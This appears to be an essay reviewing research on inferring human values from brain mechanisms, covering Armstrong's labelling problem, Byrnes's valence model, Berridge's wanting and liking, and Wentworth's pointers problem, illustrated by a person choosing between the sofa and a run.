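### What a part of the mind means

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* looks for evidence that would justify giving a name to part of Alice's program. Suppose one part produces a higher number when Bob looks confident. The number might be an estimate of how good his cards are or, if she takes him for a bluffer, how bad they are. If the number for that kind of behaviour goes up each time Bob turns out to have had good cards, it probably estimates how good they are. Similarly, if x goes up for a strong hand after Alice wins with one, it is probably her estimate of her own chance of winning.

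This test fails when someone learns badly. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice think of "dolphin". Using her model of how Bob connects words, Alice guesses "New York" because it is on the coast, and her model gets worse with every round. The test would suggest that this isn't a model of Bob's associations. The post suggests that it could still count as a bad model if it belongs to a larger set of routines that Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob.

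That is a sensible way to read Alice, but it relies on something like Davidson's principle of charity, applied to the parts of a mind instead of to a whole person. The observer assumes that most of Alice's beliefs are connected to the world in the usual way, then interprets the exceptions to fit that assumption.

### Three levels of access

In 2020, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't without a further rule for inferring the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. Armstrong replied with a post that distinguishes three levels of knowledge.

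| Level | What the observer knows | What this includes for the person on the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | What the person does in every situation | They rest on weekday evenings |
| White box | Every step of the internal process | Which brain cells are active before they lie down |
| Structured white box | The internal process, with its parts labelled as beliefs, preferences and so on | Whether that activity is a preference for rest or tiredness overriding a wish to run |

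A perfect predictor has complete knowledge at the first level. Many internal processes could produce the same behaviour, though Armstrong thinks favouring simplicity is very effective for choosing between them. It is much less effective for labelling the parts of a process. On a diagram where beliefs and preferences both feed into an action selector, an observer can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing any connections. The observer can also label almost the whole brain "action selector" and leave beliefs and preferences only to pass signals along. This is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than a sensible division because it doesn't require describing where one part ends and the next begins.

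A commenter objected that dividing a system into sensible parts usually makes it easier to describe. When two hockey teams change ends, for example, someone who has described each team's aim separately from its tactics needs to change only which net each team is attacking. Armstrong answered that the division that gives the shortest description probably won't separate preferences from everything else. Neither of them had evidence from real brains, and Armstrong agreed that the question was worth investigating empirically.

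He proposes narrowing down the labels using ordinary knowledge about preferences, for example that they change more slowly than beliefs, or that sudden changes often accompany a personal crisis. This would rule out most absurd labellings, but it wouldn't settle the case of the sofa, where the person may have both liked resting and wished to run for years.

### A valuation system in the brain

Byrnes thinks the brain has separate systems for learning and for deciding what is good. On his account, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts life with no useful content and learns from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits that genes specify directly. These circuits produce *innate drives*, which make eating when hungry good and pain bad, and they train the rest of the brain much as a reward signal trains a program. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus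 and brainstem have the greatest variety of cell types, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. This is what we would expect if evolution had built many specialised circuits in the deep regions and a large, repetitive learning system in the cortex and cerebellum.

In *Valence & Normativity*, a post in a blog series, Byrnes describes *valence*, a single number that the brain assigns to each thought. If the thought "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If it has negative valence, another thought replaces it. Valence comes either from an innate drive or from the brain's guess, based on past experience, about what the drives would favour.

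If Byrnes is right, labelling parts of the brain is less arbitrary than Armstrong's diagrams suggest. A signal that determines which plans the brain keeps, and that ultimately comes from hunger, pain and affection, is a much better candidate for "preference" than a part picked at random.

But Byrnes doesn't equate a person's goals with innate drives or valence. A goal such as getting out of debt consists of concepts the person has learned, and the hypothalamus has no concept of debt. The valence of a plan also depends on which aspects of it the person is thinking about. Byrnes roughly models it as a weighted average over the parts of a thought, where attention affects the weights. Suppose that for the person on the sofa, the health benefits of a run have a valence of +4 and the cold has a valence of −6.

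- On Sunday, 80% of their attention is on health, so the valence of a Tuesday run is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = +2.
- On Tuesday evening, only 30% is on health, so the valence is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = −3.

Knowing all of these numbers still wouldn't settle whether to trust Sunday's judgement or Tuesday's.

The smoker who wants to quit has a similar conflict. In Byrnes's description, the idea of a cigarette has positive valence, while the idea of having the urge to smoke has negative valence. Byrnes suggests defining people's values as roughly whatever they say when asked, but also notes that what people say depends heavily on how it will make them look, even when they are sincere. On this definition the smoker values quitting, even if that has little effect on their smoking. The choice of definition matters a great deal for a machine that has to decide whether to fetch the cigarettes, though Byrnes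 regards it as mostly a matter of words.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have found that the brain separates the pull towards a reward from the pleasure of getting it. Rats that have lost almost all of their dopamine, a chemical messenger, stop seeking food and will starve beside it. But when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths, they make the same licking movements as healthy rats. Extra dopamine makes animals work harder for sweet food without increasing those movements. Berridge calls the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", and uses quotation marks because both can occur without conscious feeling.

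Byrnes suggests in the opening post of the series, *Introduction*, that valence is closer to wanting, and that pleasure is a separate signal that helps determine it. According to *Valence series appendix A*, pleasure depends on dozens or hundreds of other signals, such as those for disgust and for social situations. So even if we find the brain's valuation system, we may have to choose between several things it measures. For example, a machine that acted on what the smoker wants would supply cigarettes that the smoker barely enjoys.

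In these experiments, researchers could call one process "liking" because they assumed that a rat licking its lips enjoys the taste, as a baby seems to. The label on the brain system therefore depends on an interpretation of behaviour, though a very safe one.

Wanting and liking are harder to label in people than in animals. *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans*, a systematic review, reports that human experiments have produced contradictory results, which raises doubts about whether the two influences are separate in us. Most of the studies defined the terms as the animal research does, but many measured wanting in much the same way as others measured liking. The review suggests that both kinds of study may have measured *expected pleasantness*, which is how much people think they will enjoy something. Expected pleasantness underlies deliberate desires, but it differs from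 both the pull and the pleasure found in animals. The contradictions may therefore come from poor measurement, and they don't refute the evidence from rats.

Pleasure may not be a single quantity that a machine could measure and add up. A 2014 study by Junichi Chikazoe and colleagues found that most brain responses linked to the pleasantness of tastes differed from those linked to the pleasantness of pictures.

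Measurements like these could still change someone's mind about the sofa. Suppose they showed that the person enjoys every weekday run far more than they expect to, and enjoys the sofa less. The friend who thought the person liked resting might well concede, because resting would then seem to depend on a false expectation. But the measurements would settle the argument only because both friends already thought enjoyment mattered. If the person ran from a sense of duty and enjoyed none of it, measuring their enjoyment would not settle the argument.

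### Desires that never reach behaviour

If values depend on the mechanism that produces behaviour, something that copies a person's behaviour might not share their values. A commenter on Christiano's post about goal inference argued that a creature could behave exactly like the commenter but have different inner experiences, some of which might be relevant to values. The commenter imagined an agent with two desires, X and Y, inside a shell that lets only X affect what it does. The agent's policy would not reveal Y. People might have similar filters that stop them from acting on some desires or even talking about them.

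Another commenter asked why anyone should treat Y as a real goal, and how a brain scan could show that it was one. If a state never affects a person's behaviour, what it does in that person can't make it a desire. It might still count as one because it resembles states that lead to action in other people, as in Lewis's example of the faulty calculator, or because the person would act on it if someone removed the filter. Either answer is reasonable, but the scan doesn't give us grounds for accepting it.

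Kosoy has considered whether agency and values are purely matters of behaviour. Her original measure of competence depends only on the agent's policy. A later version also uses the agent's source code, though mainly to identify where the agent is in the physical world. The larger change is that she broadened "policy" to include the agent's exchanges with an imagined computer that does calculations for it. Kosoy says that in a sense the policy then reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts". Two chess players who always make the same moves could then have different policies, if one calculates the moves and the other remembers them.

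Kosoy requires these calculations to take place physically, so a machine couldn't invent them to fit. But someone has to specify which physical events count as which calculations. Kosoy suggests that complicated specifications could be penalised, but then the choice of labels would again depend partly on simplicity.

An observer also has to know whose desires a brain represents. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* pointed out that people have mental models of one another. When the second friend pictures the person on the sofa longing to run, the friend's brain represents a desire that isn't the friend's own. Armstrong replied to such concerns that looking inside does get around the theorem, but only with the normative assumption that the partial preferences in people's mental models are the raw material of what they really want.

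He also expects that neuroscience will be able to show whether people are truthful when they call anchoring a bias, though he admits this is close to science fiction for now. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would say their models and data weren't good enough and wouldn't be within ten years, but was still more optimistic about this approach than about any other. If it worked, it would show whether the person on the sofa means it when they say they wish they had gone running. But people can sincerely wish for one thing and still prefer another, so the friends might then argue about how much the wish should count.

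### Values about things in a person's own model

Suppose a machine has correctly identified what someone values. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it would still have to translate this into its own understanding of the world. People care about trees, friends and strangers' happiness, and they infer all of these from what they see and hear. In statistics, such inferred quantities are *latent variables*. Wentworth imagines an ideally rational person who chooses the action a that maximises

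E[u(X) | a],

where X stands for the latent variables in the person's own model of the world, u is how much the person values them, and E is the average according to that model. The person's choices depend on their estimate of X, but what they care about is X itself. They want their friends to be happy, and would not be satisfied with friends who only looked happy.

A machine that fails to separate what a person values from what they notice could do terrible harm. In Wentworth's example, a machine shows someone pictures of possible worlds and records which they prefer. The person ranks a world low when they notice a news report about mass graves, but misses the killings in worlds where nobody reports them. The machine infers that the person wants killings kept out of the news.

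The obvious remedy, pursuing what the person cares about in the real world, works only if those things exist there. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts. If the machine uses that person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, and if it uses a better model, that model won't contain ghosts. Many cases are easier. Almost any good model would include the concept of a tree, because examining one tree teaches you about others. Wentworth thinks a general method could probably match most such concepts between models and flag the ones with no match, though he sees no obviously correct way to deal with those.

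Wentworth also argues that choices can't reveal how much people value the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect. This is true of the choices people actually make, but it is less of a problem for a perfect predictor, which can also predict what someone would do if offered the chance to help a stranger in secret. Inferring the person's values from that prediction would still require knowing what they believed about the offer.

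De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes filling such gaps by inferring some values from others, on the grounds that human values have a rational structure. If someone values their health and believes that running protects it, a machine could infer that they value running. We often understand people we know well this way. In the case of the person on the sofa, this method favours the second friend, but only because it assumes that the person's values fit together as they rationally should.

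Suppose the person wants to run because they believe that sweating clears unnamed toxins from the body. Nothing in physiology matches their idea of these toxins, so a machine that knew this value exactly would still have to decide what to do about it. Another commenter, who had written about the problem before Wentworth, suggested revising our ideas in the ways we would endorse ourselves, since people often discover that something they cared about doesn't exist. One person who learned the truth about sweat might give up running, and another might keep running after deciding that the point had always been to feel fresh afterwards.
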